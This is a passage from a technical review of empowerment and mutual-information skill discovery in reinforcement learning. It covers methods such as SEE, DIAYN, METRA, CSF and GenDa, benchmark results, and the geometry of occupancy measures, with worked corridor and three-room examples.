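with the level $\nu$ set so that the shares add up to $P$. One can picture each channel as a tank whose floor is at height $1/\rho_i$. Water poured into connected tanks fills the deepest one first and reaches a shallower one only when the level rises above its floor.

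Suppose a robot has two kinds of push, with strengths 4 and 1. The floors are then at 0.25 and 1. With a power of 0.5, all of it goes into the stronger push and the capacity is 0.79 bits. With a power of 2, the level rises to 1.625, the stronger push receives 1.375 and the weaker one 0.625, and the capacity is 1.70 bits. Because the weaker push contributes nothing at a power of 0.5, the designer's choice of power limit also determines which kinds of influence count.

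The quality of the linear model is limited by its training data. Ji and colleagues point out that LatentGCE's data must cover enough of the possible action sequences in the places where empowerment is high, which becomes harder as the number of actions and moving parts grows.

### Practising before the goal arrives

In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) test most directly whether empowerment prepares an agent for a later task. They train an agent to seek empowerment, then give it a goal and measure how quickly it learns to reach that goal. They use gridworlds small enough to calculate empowerment exactly, so estimation errors don't affect their results.

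Their reward is a new version of empowerment that spares the designer from choosing a horizon. *Discounted empowerment* adds up the values for all horizons, giving less weight to longer ones:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^{k}\,\max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_k)} I(A_0,\dots,A_k;\,S_{k+1}\mid S_0=s).$$

Schneider and colleagues set $\lambda=0.95$ and $H=32$, the length of an episode.

A corridor of five cells shows why it helps to sum discounted empowerment over several horizons. A robot can step left, step right or stay. After four steps it can be in any of the five cells wherever it started, so its four-step empowerment is 2.32 bits everywhere. From the middle, it can reach three cells in one step and all five in two. From the end, it can reach two cells in one step, three in two and four in three. Summed over the first four horizons, discounted empowerment is 7.88 in the middle and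 6.30 at the end. Longer horizons add the same amount to both. The middle scores higher because the robot can reach the other cells sooner from there, which is an advantage if its next goal is a random cell.

The agents in the experiment had five actions, namely four moves and waiting. The procedure was as follows:

1. Calculate the empowerment of every cell.
2. Train a neural network policy with these values as the reward.
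3. Replace the reward with 1 for reaching a particular goal cell, and continue training the same network.

The experiments used four types of learner. REINFORCE, the simplest, adjusts its policy according to the total reward of whole episodes. Actor-critic agents also learn to predict future reward, which makes their updates less noisy. PPO is a more advanced actor-critic method, and DQN learns the value of each action instead of a policy. REINFORCE and actor-critic agents received only their location, and Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned them separately on every valid goal cell, for 835 runs per algorithm over five random seeds. PPO and DQN agents received an image showing the goal, which changed randomly each episode.

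| Learner | Effect of pre-training with discounted empowerment |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | clearly faster learning |
| REINFORCE with a baseline to reduce noise | clearly faster learning |
| Actor-critic | faster learning, by a smaller margin |
| PPO | no clear improvement, no harm |
| DQN | somewhat faster learning and better final performance |

The baseline in each row is the same learner starting from random weights. Schneider and colleagues present the results as learning curves and do not quantify the gain. They suggest that empowerment makes learning less noisy, so it helps least where the algorithm already reduces noise well.

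With REINFORCE, fixed horizons that were too short or too long gave smaller gains, while discounted empowerment did well without horizon tuning and was not sensitive to $\lambda$. Pre-training also helped in a version of the grid where the agent slipped sideways on one move in five, although that test used five-step empowerment and only REINFORCE.

Another comparison tested the two uses of empowerment that Salge and colleagues distinguish. One set of agents learned to go to cells with high empowerment. Another set learned to imitate the action probabilities that achieve capacity in each cell, which makes their next states as varied as possible but does not direct them toward any particular cell. Both sets adapted faster than agents without pre-training, and the agents that sought high-empowerment cells adapted fastest.

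This study measures speed of learning, one of the four criteria for doing well later, and averages it over goals. The learning curves start when the agent receives a goal, so they exclude each REINFORCE agent's 16 million steps of pre-training. Excluding these steps is fair if the agent would otherwise have been idle. The same pre-training also serves every goal.

Schneider and colleagues used every cell as a goal, so they did not select goals that favoured their method. But they also weighted every cell equally, which is the assumption under which the number of reachable cells is a good guide to later success. They did not test a skewed distribution of goals, such as one with most goals in dead ends.

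They also compared empowerment pre-training only with no pre-training, so another reward might have worked just as well. They scaled the rewards so that the most empowered cell was worth 1, and nearby cells were often worth nearly as much. In effect, pre-training taught the agent to travel to one area, with plenty of rewards to guide it there. An agent pre-trained to travel to some other cell, or to visit as many cells as possible, might also have learned useful things about moving around.

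### Estimating empowerment from recorded behaviour

In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimate empowerment from recordings of an agent whose aims are unknown. Organisations often have a lot of this data, for example from robots. The usual estimators don't work on it because they compare the outcome with the agent's aims, which the recordings don't include.

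Garg and colleagues define empowerment through a set of 50 numbered policies, or skills. The agent draws a number $z$ at random and follows that policy, and the empowerment of a state is the largest mutual information between $z$ and a later state that any set of 50 policies could achieve from there. It depends on the policies only through their occupancy measures, which satisfy a recursion:

$$\rho^{z}(x\mid s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho^{z}(x\mid s')+(1-\gamma)\,\delta_{x,s}.$$

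Here $\rho^{z}(x\mid s,a)$ is the share of its future that an agent will spend in state $x$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $z$. It equals $\gamma$ times the share from the next state on, plus $1-\gamma$ for the present moment if the agent is already in $x$ ($\delta_{x,s}$ is 1 if $x=s$ and 0 otherwise). With $\gamma=0.9$, the robot that goes left at once from the hall will spend $0.9\times 1+0=0.9$ of its future in the kitchen.

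The recursion needs only single recorded steps, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the state that followed. By combining steps from different recordings, a network can therefore learn the occupancy of a policy that nobody has run. Garg and colleagues train this network, the *occupancy model*, together with the policies. It predicts where each of the 50 policies would spend its time, and they adjust the policies to make the predicted occupancies easier to tell apart. A constraint of preset strength keeps the policies close to actions in the data, since the predictions are unreliable for actions that nobody recorded.

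The mutual information between $z$ and the predicted later state is then the estimate of empowerment.

The researchers tested the method in environments from OGBench, a published benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals. Nobody can calculate the true empowerment in these environments, so they checked whether the estimates made sense. In a maze, the estimate was highest at two junctions and low in dead ends. In a maze with one-way teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, it dropped steeply at the entrances. In an arena with a simulated ant and a ball, the estimate was highest around the ball. It rose as the ant approached, fell sharply when the ant kicked the ball away, and rose again as the ant caught up with it. The researchers also adapted four existing estimators for recorded data, but none produced comparable maps of empowerment.

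A robot arm that moves a cube is a less reassuring example. The empowerment estimate rises as the gripper approaches the cube but falls once the arm carries it, because the gripper has to stay closed and so has fewer options. Yet if the next task is to put the cube somewhere else, an arm already holding it is closer to finishing than one that hasn't picked it up.

#### A bonus for passing through empowered states

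Garg and colleagues then froze the empowerment estimate and used it to help agents that were learning to reach goals. They trained a network to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere in an episode, before or after the current step, and gave the policy a bonus for actions with a high prediction. An agent could therefore leave a highly empowered state, such as a junction, without losing credit for reaching it. If empowerment were simply added to the reward, the agent might stay there. The bonus shrank to zero over the first half of training.

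This design suits agents that already have a goal, as these did. Each episode began from a fixed starting point with a goal drawn uniformly at random, and the agent received a reward only when it reached the goal. The plain learner, *contrastive RL*, used the same recordings but no exploration bonus.

| Task | Possible goals | Recordings with which the bonus helped | Recordings with which it made little difference |
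|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 25 | long journeys; short segments | near-random wandering |
| Point in a maze with teleporters | 41 | short segments | long journeys |
| Ant pushing a ball | 8 | none | long journeys; short segments |
| Arm moving a cube | 30 | purposeful play; noisy play | none |

The bonus improved the plain learner's results in five of nine cases and did not worsen them in the other four. It also improved learning on some tasks when Garg and colleagues added it to RND or to SUPE, an exploration method that learns skills from the recordings and then chooses among them. All these results are success rates during training, averaged over five random seeds.

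Surprisingly, the bonus did not help on the ball task, even though the empowerment estimate peaks exactly where the ant must go. An estimate that looks right on a map can evidently be of little use for learning the task.

The method is also sensitive to how strongly it constrains policies towards recorded actions. Garg and colleagues found that this strength has to stay within about a tenfold range. When the constraint was ten times too strong, estimated empowerment had a dip at the ball instead of a peak. In the recordings made up of short segments, ants near the ball were nearly always dribbling it, so all 50 policies learned to dribble and became impossible to tell apart. More generally, an estimate from recordings partly reflects the recorded agent's habits. A place can look unimportant because the agent never tried other actions there, even if a later goal requires those actions.

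This study measures both attainment and speed of learning by tracking the probability of reaching the goal during training. Its environments and recordings come from a benchmark that other researchers designed, which makes the tests more independent of the metric than in most work on empowerment. But Garg and colleagues chose the starting points and goals themselves. They left out the teleporter entrances, where the estimate is low, because an agent can't stay there. They also tried three sizes of bonus on each task and reported the best, an advantage the plain learner lacked because it has no bonus. Because the agents knew their goal from the start of each episode, the tests don't show whether an agent could use empowerment to choose where to wait for a goal.

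### Going where many skills work

Ji and colleagues' SEE algorithm (Skills Estimate Empowerment) comes closer to producing an agent that waits in a good position. It trains two policies. The *skill policy* receives a label and uses a version of contrastive skill learning to learn behavior that reveals the label. The *potential policy* learns to go to states from which the skill policy works well. It receives no goal or label, and its only reward is the estimated empowerment of the states it visits.

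The estimate comes from a classifier that sees where a skill started and a state it reached later, and has to guess the label $z$. Each guess earns a score:

$$\log\frac{q(z\mid s_0,s_{+})}{p(z)}.$$

Suppose there are four equally likely skills. In an open hall, they lead in four directions, and the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The average score is $\log_2(0.9/0.25)$, or 1.85 bits. In a locked cupboard, all four skills end the same way, so the classifier gives each label a probability of 0.25 and the average score is 0. The average score is a lower bound on empowerment, which is closed-loop here because the skills can react to what the agent sees. SEE replaces the four labels with a continuous range and rates a state by averaging the expected scores of eight random skills that start there.

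Every training episode has two stages. The potential policy runs for a fixed number of steps, and then the agent draws a skill label at random and follows that skill until the episode ends. The agent therefore practises its skills wherever the potential policy takes it. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, the potential policy no longer reliably reached the centre of the arena or the blocks.

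The paper proves that if the classifier is perfect and each update makes the best possible improvement, the mutual information from a given starting state never goes down. According to the paper, neither condition holds with neural networks.

#### Which variables count

In environments with continuous positions, Ji and colleagues add noise to the states that the classifier sees, so that tiny movements don't count as influence. Without this noise, a robot could transmit nearly 10 bits by choosing among 1,000 closely spaced stopping points in a hall, but only 1 bit by choosing between the kitchen and the library.

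They also restrict empowerment to variables they consider meaningful. In Crafter, only the agent's inventory counts. If health, hunger and thirst counted as well, the agent could gain empowerment by learning to control them precisely, for instance with a skill that lowers its own health. The policies still receive the full observation, but the classifier has to identify the skill from the inventory alone.

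In the ant experiments, when all 42 numbers describing the ant and the ball counted, the potential policy walked to the centre of the arena and stayed there, and the skills spread out in all directions. When only the ball's position counted, the potential policy walked to the ball, and the skills kicked and dribbled it in different directions. If someone later wants the ball moved, the second agent is already beside it, while the first may not be. The ant and the physics are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the researchers' choice of what counted, much as the choice of sensors determined whether Klyubin's robot stayed near the box.

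In BuilderBench, where a gripper can move three cubes, only the positions of the cubes counted. The potential policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, and the skills knocked the cubes in different directions. LatentGCE and Mohamed and Rezende's method both did worse in all three settings. In BuilderBench, for example, they disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them. Ji and colleagues had to fill in missing parts of both methods, so the original researchers might have got better results.

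The potential policies were judged by the agent's distance from the centre, the ball or the cubes. Each target was chosen because empowerment was expected to be high there, so these tests are not independent of the metric. They show that SEE leads agents to such places, but not that those are good places to be when a goal arrives.

#### Crafter

Crafter's designers chose its 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and defeating an enemy, without empowerment in mind. SEE agents unlocked 7 to 8 of them per episode without being rewarded for any. Ji and colleagues compare this with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external rewards, as reported in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) by Faisal Mohamed and colleagues. In selected episodes, the agents also built shelters from plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared. An agent rewarded only for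 staying alive learned to survive but not to craft.

The comparison with 5.5 is not quite even. Ji and colleagues report 1 billion training steps for their result but list 2 billion per run in their settings. SEE also took 0.9 extra simulator steps for each step counted, because it copies states and tries out new skills from them.

Another result makes it hard to credit the achievements to empowerment. SEE normally starts with a simplified reward for its skills, which encourages exploration, and gradually changes it into one that gives a valid lower bound on empowerment. When Ji and colleagues kept the simplified reward throughout, the agents unlocked more than 9 achievements, the most of any version in this experiment, although the estimate was no longer a bound on empowerment. Agents trained with the valid reward from the start unlocked far fewer.

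Of the four criteria, the achievement count is closest to average value with every achievement equally important. It differs in that no one asks the agent for a particular achievement. If someone picked one of the 22 achievements at random after the episode, the agent would already have unlocked it about a third of the time. An agent told beforehand which achievement was wanted could choose a suitable skill and might do much better, or it might have no skill that reliably produced that achievement.

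The list of achievements predates SEE, but the test isn't fully independent of the metric. Many of the achievements involve gathering materials or making tools, which are the changes that appear in the inventory. Counting only the inventory therefore directed the agent towards many of the scored achievements.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* includes no test, in its main experiments or appendices, in which the agent receives a reward after it has prepared. The two-stage episodes would make such a test fairly simple. After the potential policy finished, the researchers could choose a target location for the ball, let the agent pick the most suitable skill or learn a new one, and compare the result with that of an agent that had waited somewhere else.

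## Skill discovery by mutual information

SEE trains skills to find out which places are good starting points. Most researchers who work on skills want the skills themselves, as a repertoire that an agent practises before it has a goal and uses once it is given one. The labels that select the skills mean nothing when training starts, and nobody tells the agent what to do for each label.

### From a label to a reward

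The usual training loop has four steps:

1. Draw a label $z$ from a distribution $p(z)$, for example one of $N$ equally likely numbers.
2. Run the policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$, which chooses actions from the state and the label, and keep the same label for the whole episode.
3. Show a classifier the states that the agent reached, but not the label. The classifier gives each possible label a probability $q(z\mid s)$.
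4. Reward the policy if the true label received a high probability, then train the classifier on the correct answer.

The exact form of the reward comes from the mutual information between the label and the state:

$$I(Z;S)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big].$$

Here $p(z\mid s)$ is the true probability that label $z$ is in use when the agent is in state $s$. It depends on where every skill goes, so nobody knows it exactly. As with Mohamed and Rezende's decoder, replacing it with the classifier's guess can only lower the result:

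$$I(Z;S)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big].$$

The expression in the last bracket is the reward. Increasing the average reward raises a lower bound on the mutual information, which is the effective empowerment of the agent's repertoire. With $N$ equally likely labels, the bound can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits.

Suppose the robot in the three-room building has two labels. Early in training, it happens to enter the kitchen with probability 0.6 under label 1 and 0.4 under label 2. It otherwise enters the library. A well-trained classifier that sees the kitchen gives label 1 a probability of 0.6. Under label 1, the reward is therefore $\log_2(0.6/0.5)=0.26$ bits for entering the kitchen and $\log_2(0.4/0.5)=-0.32$ bits for entering the library. The robot learns to enter the kitchen more often under label 1, the classifier becomes more confident, and the difference between the rewards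 grows. By the end of training, the robot always enters the kitchen under label 1 and the library under label 2, and the reward is 1 bit. If the robot had happened to favor the kitchen under label 2 early in training, the labels would have ended up swapped.

### What the main methods maximise

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, applied the scheme to the state in which a skill ends. In a grid world where the agent was pushed in a random direction after one step in five, 30 skills learned to travel to different small areas. A second grid world had a square room in which only left and right were safe on half the cells, and only up and down on the other half. A wrong move sent the agent to a trap. Because moves sometimes failed, an agent that fixed its moves in advance soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on, so its open-loop empowerment was higher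 in a narrow corridor outside the room. The learned skills depended on the current state, so the agent could use them to cross the room safely.

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) also allows the agent to learn how often to draw each label, although, as *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) points out, Gregor and colleagues kept these probabilities fixed in their experiments. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, tested the learned version on a simulated running body called the half-cheetah. It soon drew only a handful of labels, because skills that were already distinct came up more often and so got most of the practice. Their own method, DIAYN, keeps all labels equally likely. It also shows the classifier every state along the way and rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can:

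$$I(S;Z)+H(A\mid S,Z).$$

In Ji and colleagues' summary, DADS (Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills) uses $I(Z;S'\mid S)$, the information that the label provides about the next state given the current state. DADS learns to predict the next state from the current state and the label, so the agent can later plan a sequence of skills before it acts.

METRA and contrastive successor features (CSF) appeared later, partly in response to a weakness in the earlier methods. The table compares all five.

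| Method | What training increases | What distinguishes the skills |
|---|---|---|
| VIC | $I(Z;S_T\mid S_0)$ | the final state |
| DIAYN | $I(Z;S)$ plus randomness of actions | every state visited |
| DADS | $I(Z;S'\mid S)$ | the next state, given the current one |
| METRA | distance travelled in the direction given by the label | the change from one state to the next |
| CSF | a bound on $I(Z;S,S')$ for the classifier, and part of that bound for the policy | the change from one state to the next |

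### Distinguishable skills that do almost nothing

A robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor whose 21 cells are numbered from −10 to 10. It has ten steps, and in each it can stay or move one cell. It receives one of two equally likely labels, −1 or +1. In a short-range repertoire, the robot moves one cell left for label −1 or one cell right for label +1, then stays there. In a long-range repertoire, each label sets the same direction as before, but the robot continues to the end of the corridor.

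| Repertoire | Mutual information, label and final cell | Classifier reward summed over ten steps | METRA's objective | Other cells the robot can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 1 bit | 10 bits | 1 | 2 of 20 |
| Bold | 1 bit | 10 bits | 10 | 20 of 20 |

In both repertoires, the classifier can always identify the label from the first step, so the policy cannot get a higher reward. But if someone later asks the robot to visit one of the other 20 cells, chosen at random, the timid repertoire succeeds one time in ten and the bold one always succeeds.

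With 20 labels instead of two, the skills would have to spread out, because the corridor has a limited number of cells. A robot with joints has no such limit in practice, because it can hold a thousand slightly different poses while staying in place, and a good classifier can tell them apart.

Eysenbach and colleagues recognised this problem and added the reward for random actions to address it. A robot that moves partly at random next to its starting cell will sometimes cross to the other side, where the classifier mistakes one skill for the other. Further from the start, it can move just as randomly without causing confusion. They prove that on a square grid, two skills that each cover half the cells score close to the maximum, and that the gap shrinks as the grid grows. Without the reward for randomness, two skills that stayed still on neighbouring cells would score just as well as two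 that divided the grid between them.

The remedy has not been enough on more complicated bodies. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) found in *METRA* that DIAYN and DADS left large parts of their environments unexplored. They trace this to how mutual information is defined, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of states and labels and the distribution the two would have if they were independent. This divergence depends on how much the skills' states overlap, but not on how far apart they are.

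METRA replaces it with the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. "Far" here means *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps that lead from one state to another. Unlike a difference between pixels, this makes sense even if the agent sees only images. After some simplification, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^{\top}z\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|\le 1\ \text{ for neighbouring states}.$$

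The network $\phi$ assigns every state a position on a map with only a few dimensions. The label $z$ is a direction on the map, and the policy earns reward for moving in that direction. The constraint limits each step in the world to at most one unit on the map. Without it, the network could increase the reward by stretching the map while the robot barely moved. In the corridor, $\phi$ can be the cell number. The timid repertoire then scores 1, the most that any permitted map can give it, and the bold one scores 10.

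Park, Rybkin and Levine point out the drawback that distance on their map is the same in both directions, even when the number of steps differs. Suppose a slide takes the robot from a platform to the floor in one step, and the stairs back up take 50. The platform and the floor can be at most one unit apart on the map, so METRA gives the robot little reward for learning to climb the stairs, even if many later goals are on the platform.

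### Whether mutual information was at fault

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) They first show that METRA in practice enforces its constraint only on average. After they had trained it on a simulated four-legged ant, the average squared length of a step on the map was 0.9884, but single steps varied. They then prove that learning the map under this looser constraint approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information:

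$$I(S,S';Z)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{z'}\,e^{(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z'}\Big].$$

The first term is large when movement on the map matches the label in use. The second subtracts the match with labels drawn at random, so a movement that fits every label doesn't score highly. The paper's own algorithm, CSF, learns the map directly from this bound, without a separate constraint. Because the reward is a product with $z$, CSF can use one network to predict how far the agent will travel along each dimension of the map, then multiply that prediction by a label to get the label's value.

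CSF performed about as well as METRA, but this doesn't show that maximising mutual information is enough, because CSF trains the policy on only the first term of the bound. When Zheng and colleagues trained the policy on the whole bound, CSF failed to discover skills on the ant. It also failed when they compared movement and label with a formula other than this product. So a bound on mutual information works well for learning the map, but the policy needs a reward that also favours distance.

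### Using a repertoire once a goal arrives

The simplest method is to run every skill, see how much reward each one collects and keep the best. On some standard tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, DIAYN had already learned several skills that solved the task before it received any reward for it. If the goal is a particular state $g$, METRA doesn't need to try anything. It reads the direction off its map:

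$$z=\frac{\phi(g)-\phi(s)}{\|\phi(g)-\phi(s)\|}.$$

A robot that must go from cell 3 of the corridor to cell 7 gets $z=+1$. With this rule, METRA did best on five goal-reaching tasks in a comparison with two other skill methods, one of them DIAYN, and with LEXA, which explores where its world model's predictions are uncertain and trains a separate policy to reach goals. Zheng and colleagues measured the share of time that an agent spent at the goal and found that all the methods performed similarly on the half-cheetah, while METRA was best on a simulated humanoid, slightly ahead of CSF.

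A goal can also be a demonstration to imitate, in which case DIAYN uses its classifier to pick the skill most likely to have produced the demonstrated states. With this method the half-cheetah could imitate standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand, presumably because none of its skills came close to one.

If no skill is good enough, the agent can continue training the best one on the new reward. Eysenbach and colleagues did this on the half-cheetah, the ant and a one-legged hopper, and on all three the agent learned faster than one that started from random weights. Their learning curves leave out pre-training, as do Schneider and colleagues' curves for empowerment.

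The third method is to combine skills. A higher-level controller chooses a label, the corresponding skill runs for a fixed number of steps, and then the controller chooses again. The skills no longer change. Aubret and colleagues explain that this turns a long series of small actions into a short series of decisions, which makes it easier to work out which decisions led to a reward. However, running each skill for several steps makes control less precise. If the bold skills in the corridor run for five steps at a time, the robot can stop only in cells −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. Running them for one step at a time lets it stop anywhere, but then the controller makes as many decisions as it would without skills.

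Eysenbach and colleagues tested such controllers on a half-cheetah that had to jump hurdles, choosing a skill every 10 steps, and on an ant that had to visit five points in order, choosing a skill every 100 steps. The controllers did better than two standard learning algorithms and the information-gain method VIME. The ant did better still when the classifier received only the ant's centre of mass during practice, so that skills had to differ in where they moved the body. Restricting the classifier's input in this way relies on a guess about the later goal, as does the choice of sensors in empowerment.

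*IR-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) trains VIC-style skills but penalises the agent for letting its actions depend on the skill label. The actions then depend on the label only where necessary, such as at a junction where different skills must turn different ways. The method transfers these places as sub-goals to guide exploration, and agents learned to reach new goals in unfamiliar grid worlds with less experience.

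### The benchmark of 2021

Early studies of skills used different tasks and different learning algorithms, so it was hard to say whether one intrinsic reward was better than another. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, therefore published the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It has three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

- a two-legged walker that has to stand, walk, run or flip;
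- a four-legged body that has to stand, walk, run or jump;
- a robot arm that has to reach one of four positions.

In the benchmark, an agent practises with one body for 2 million steps without a task, then has 100,000 steps to adapt to a task it is given. Its score is its performance divided by that of the same learning algorithm after 2 million steps on the task itself. The score therefore reflects how fast the agent learns more than how well it would eventually perform.

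Laskin and colleagues tested eight intrinsic rewards with ten random seeds each. Three were based on prediction error or model uncertainty (ICM, RND and Disagreement), two on state entropy (APT and ProtoRL), and three on skills (DIAYN, SMM and APS), though APS also rewarded entropy. No method solved the benchmark. Two years later, Park, Rybkin and Levine reported that pure exploration methods, which reward uncertainty or high state entropy, performed best on the field's benchmarks, including this one. By that measure, learning skills prepared agents less well than pure exploration did.

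Agents that learn a model of the world from images soon achieved near-optimal scores on the benchmark, as *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports. According to the paper, the benchmark's main limitation is that the environment hardly changes between practice and task. A model learned during practice therefore remains correct during the task.

METRA's own tests seemed to reverse the ranking. In most of its five environments, it covered more ground than the exploration methods, which kept finding new combinations of joint angles without travelling far. It was also the first method to learn varied ways of moving a four-legged body and a humanoid around from images alone. But the comparisons with exploration methods mostly counted how many squares of floor an agent visited, and LEXA was the only one of those methods also tested on later tasks.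 Visiting many squares is good preparation for reaching a place, but it is little evidence of how well an agent would do on the walker's tasks of standing still or doing a flip.

### Results since 2025

Visiting many places during training was not enough, even when the later goals were places. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), a different group from METRA's, started METRA's agent from a different point than in training. The same label then produced a different path, because the skill had learned to respond to the agent's coordinates as well as to the label.

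Their method, GenDa, builds on METRA and changes two things. The first concerns old experience. As the map $\phi$ changes during training, a label that once meant "left" may come to mean "right", but the stored episodes still carry the old label. GenDa gives each stored episode a new label, namely the direction in which it went on the current map. The second change hides the agent's location from the skills. An encoder produces a summary $\ell$ of the state that maximises

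$$I(\ell;s)-I(\ell;\phi(s)).$$

The summary therefore keeps what the map leaves out. Because the map mostly records the body's position, the summary mostly records its posture. The skills receive only the summary as input, while the higher-level controller still receives everything.

Park and colleagues then froze the skills and trained a controller for 20,000 steps to reach a goal location. The table gives success rates averaged over four seeds for bodies that sense their own joints and position.

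| Body | Task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | fixed start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid | random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid | easy maze | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Humanoid | hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Four-legged | fixed start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Four-legged | random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Four-legged | easy maze | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
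| Four-legged | hard maze | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

With a random start, METRA's success rate fell from 52% to 4% on the humanoid and from 81% to 4% on the four-legged body. On a simulated dog with 38 controls, GenDa succeeded in 35% to 56% of attempts, while METRA and CSF succeeded in at most 1%. Over all 17 tasks, including some with images, the average success rates work out to 52% for GenDa, 18% for METRA and 15% for CSF. After 2 million steps of practice instead of 10 million, GenDa still beat both other methods on every humanoid task in the table.

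A variant of GenDa without the encoder that hides location covered a large area during practice but did poorly from random starts. Measuring that area before the goals arrived would not have revealed the problem.

Some of these averages are uncertain. For example, GenDa's success rate in the easy maze with the four-legged body was 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The tests on later tasks also left out agents prepared by curiosity or entropy and agents that learned from scratch. The results show clear progress among skill methods, but they don't settle whether skills prepare an agent better than exploration does. Keller and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle this either, since they discarded the practised skills.

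### What the tasks assume about later goals

Averaging scores over a benchmark assumes a goal distribution. The 2021 benchmark weights twelve tasks equally, and eight of them are about how a body stands or moves. In GenDa's tests every goal is a location, which suits a method that learns to travel in all directions. Researchers who count the squares of floor an agent visits during practice also assume that goals will be locations, before any goal is given.

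Park and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding temporal distance favours large movements and makes it harder to learn the small ones needed to handle objects. Whether those small movements are useful depends on the goals specified later. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether CSF would work in environments like Craftax, which have many objects and chance events.

Suppose a robot can learn only eight skills, either walking to eight distant rooms or turning a dial beside it to eight positions. Either set gives 3 bits of mutual information between skills and outcomes. METRA would favour the walking skills because the rooms take more steps to reach, and a benchmark of walking tasks would score the walking skills 1 and the dial skills 0. But if 90% of later requests were for the dial, the walking skills would succeed on 10% of requests and the dial skills on 90%.

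## What has been proved about rewards revealed later

A theorem can cover every possible reward function, or a whole distribution of them, while a benchmark can test only the later goals its designers chose, such as distant rooms or dial positions. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues prove how well mutual information prepares an agent for a reward that an adversary chooses afterwards. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues extend the method to study which states are good to be in when the reward is random. Both papers represent an agent's possible futures as a geometric shape.

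### The shape of what a robot can do

In the three-room building, a policy's occupancy measure is three shares that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents spending all the time in one room. The robot starts in the hall, and with $\gamma=0.9$ its first step makes up a tenth of its discounted future, so no policy's point can reach the kitchen corner K or the library corner B.

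```
                    W
                   / \
                  /   \
                 /     \
                /       \
               /         \
              /     A     \
             /             \
            /               \
           L--------C--------R
          K...................B
```

At W the robot waits in the hall forever, with shares of 1 for the hall and 0 for the other two rooms. At L it goes left at once (0.1, 0.9 and 0), and at R it goes right at once (0.1, 0 and 0.9). Every other policy lies on or inside the triangle WLR. The policy that waits for one step is on the side between W and L, and the one that tosses a coin between the doors is at C. The triangle has no holes, because the robot can reach any point between two policies by picking one of them at random before it sets off. With more states, the shape has more dimensions and is called a *polytope*, the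 general name for flat-sided shapes such as polygons and cubes. Each corner has a policy that never acts at random.

In this picture, a reward function gives the direction in which average reward increases fastest. Points with the same average reward lie on a straight line perpendicular to that direction. To find the best policy, one slides the line in that direction as far as it can go while still touching the shape. It then touches the shape at a corner, or along a whole side if there is a tie. A reward for being in the kitchen leads to L, and a reward for being in either room leads to the side from L to R.

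Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that at least one of the best policies for every reward function lies at a corner, and that every corner is best for some reward function. A robot with a policy for each corner would therefore have a best policy for any reward that depends only on the state. They call the search for the smallest such set of policies the *vertex discovery problem*. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) shows that this problem is equivalent to finding a *convex coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every weighting of several objectives.

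### Why the skills lie equally far from their average

Skill discovery by mutual information selects some of these corners. If $\rho_z$ is the occupancy of skill $z$ and $\bar\rho$ is the average over all the skills, then

$$I(S;Z)=\sum_z p(z)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_z\,\|\,\bar\rho).$$

Mutual information is thus the average distance of the skills from their own average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

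Suppose the robot practises W, L and R equally often. The average then has shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. W lies 1.32 bits from it, and L and R each lie 1.23 bits from it. Practising W more often raises the mutual information because it puts more weight on the largest distance, but also moves the average closer to W. The gains stop when W takes up about 35% of practice. The average is then at A, with shares of 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, and all three skills lie 1.26 bits from it.

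Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the same balance holds in general. When the mutual information is at its maximum, every skill with nonzero probability is equally far from the average, and no achievable policy is further away. The skills also lie at corners of the shape, because replacing a policy inside it with the corners it mixes would increase the mutual information. Every learned skill is therefore the best policy for some later reward.

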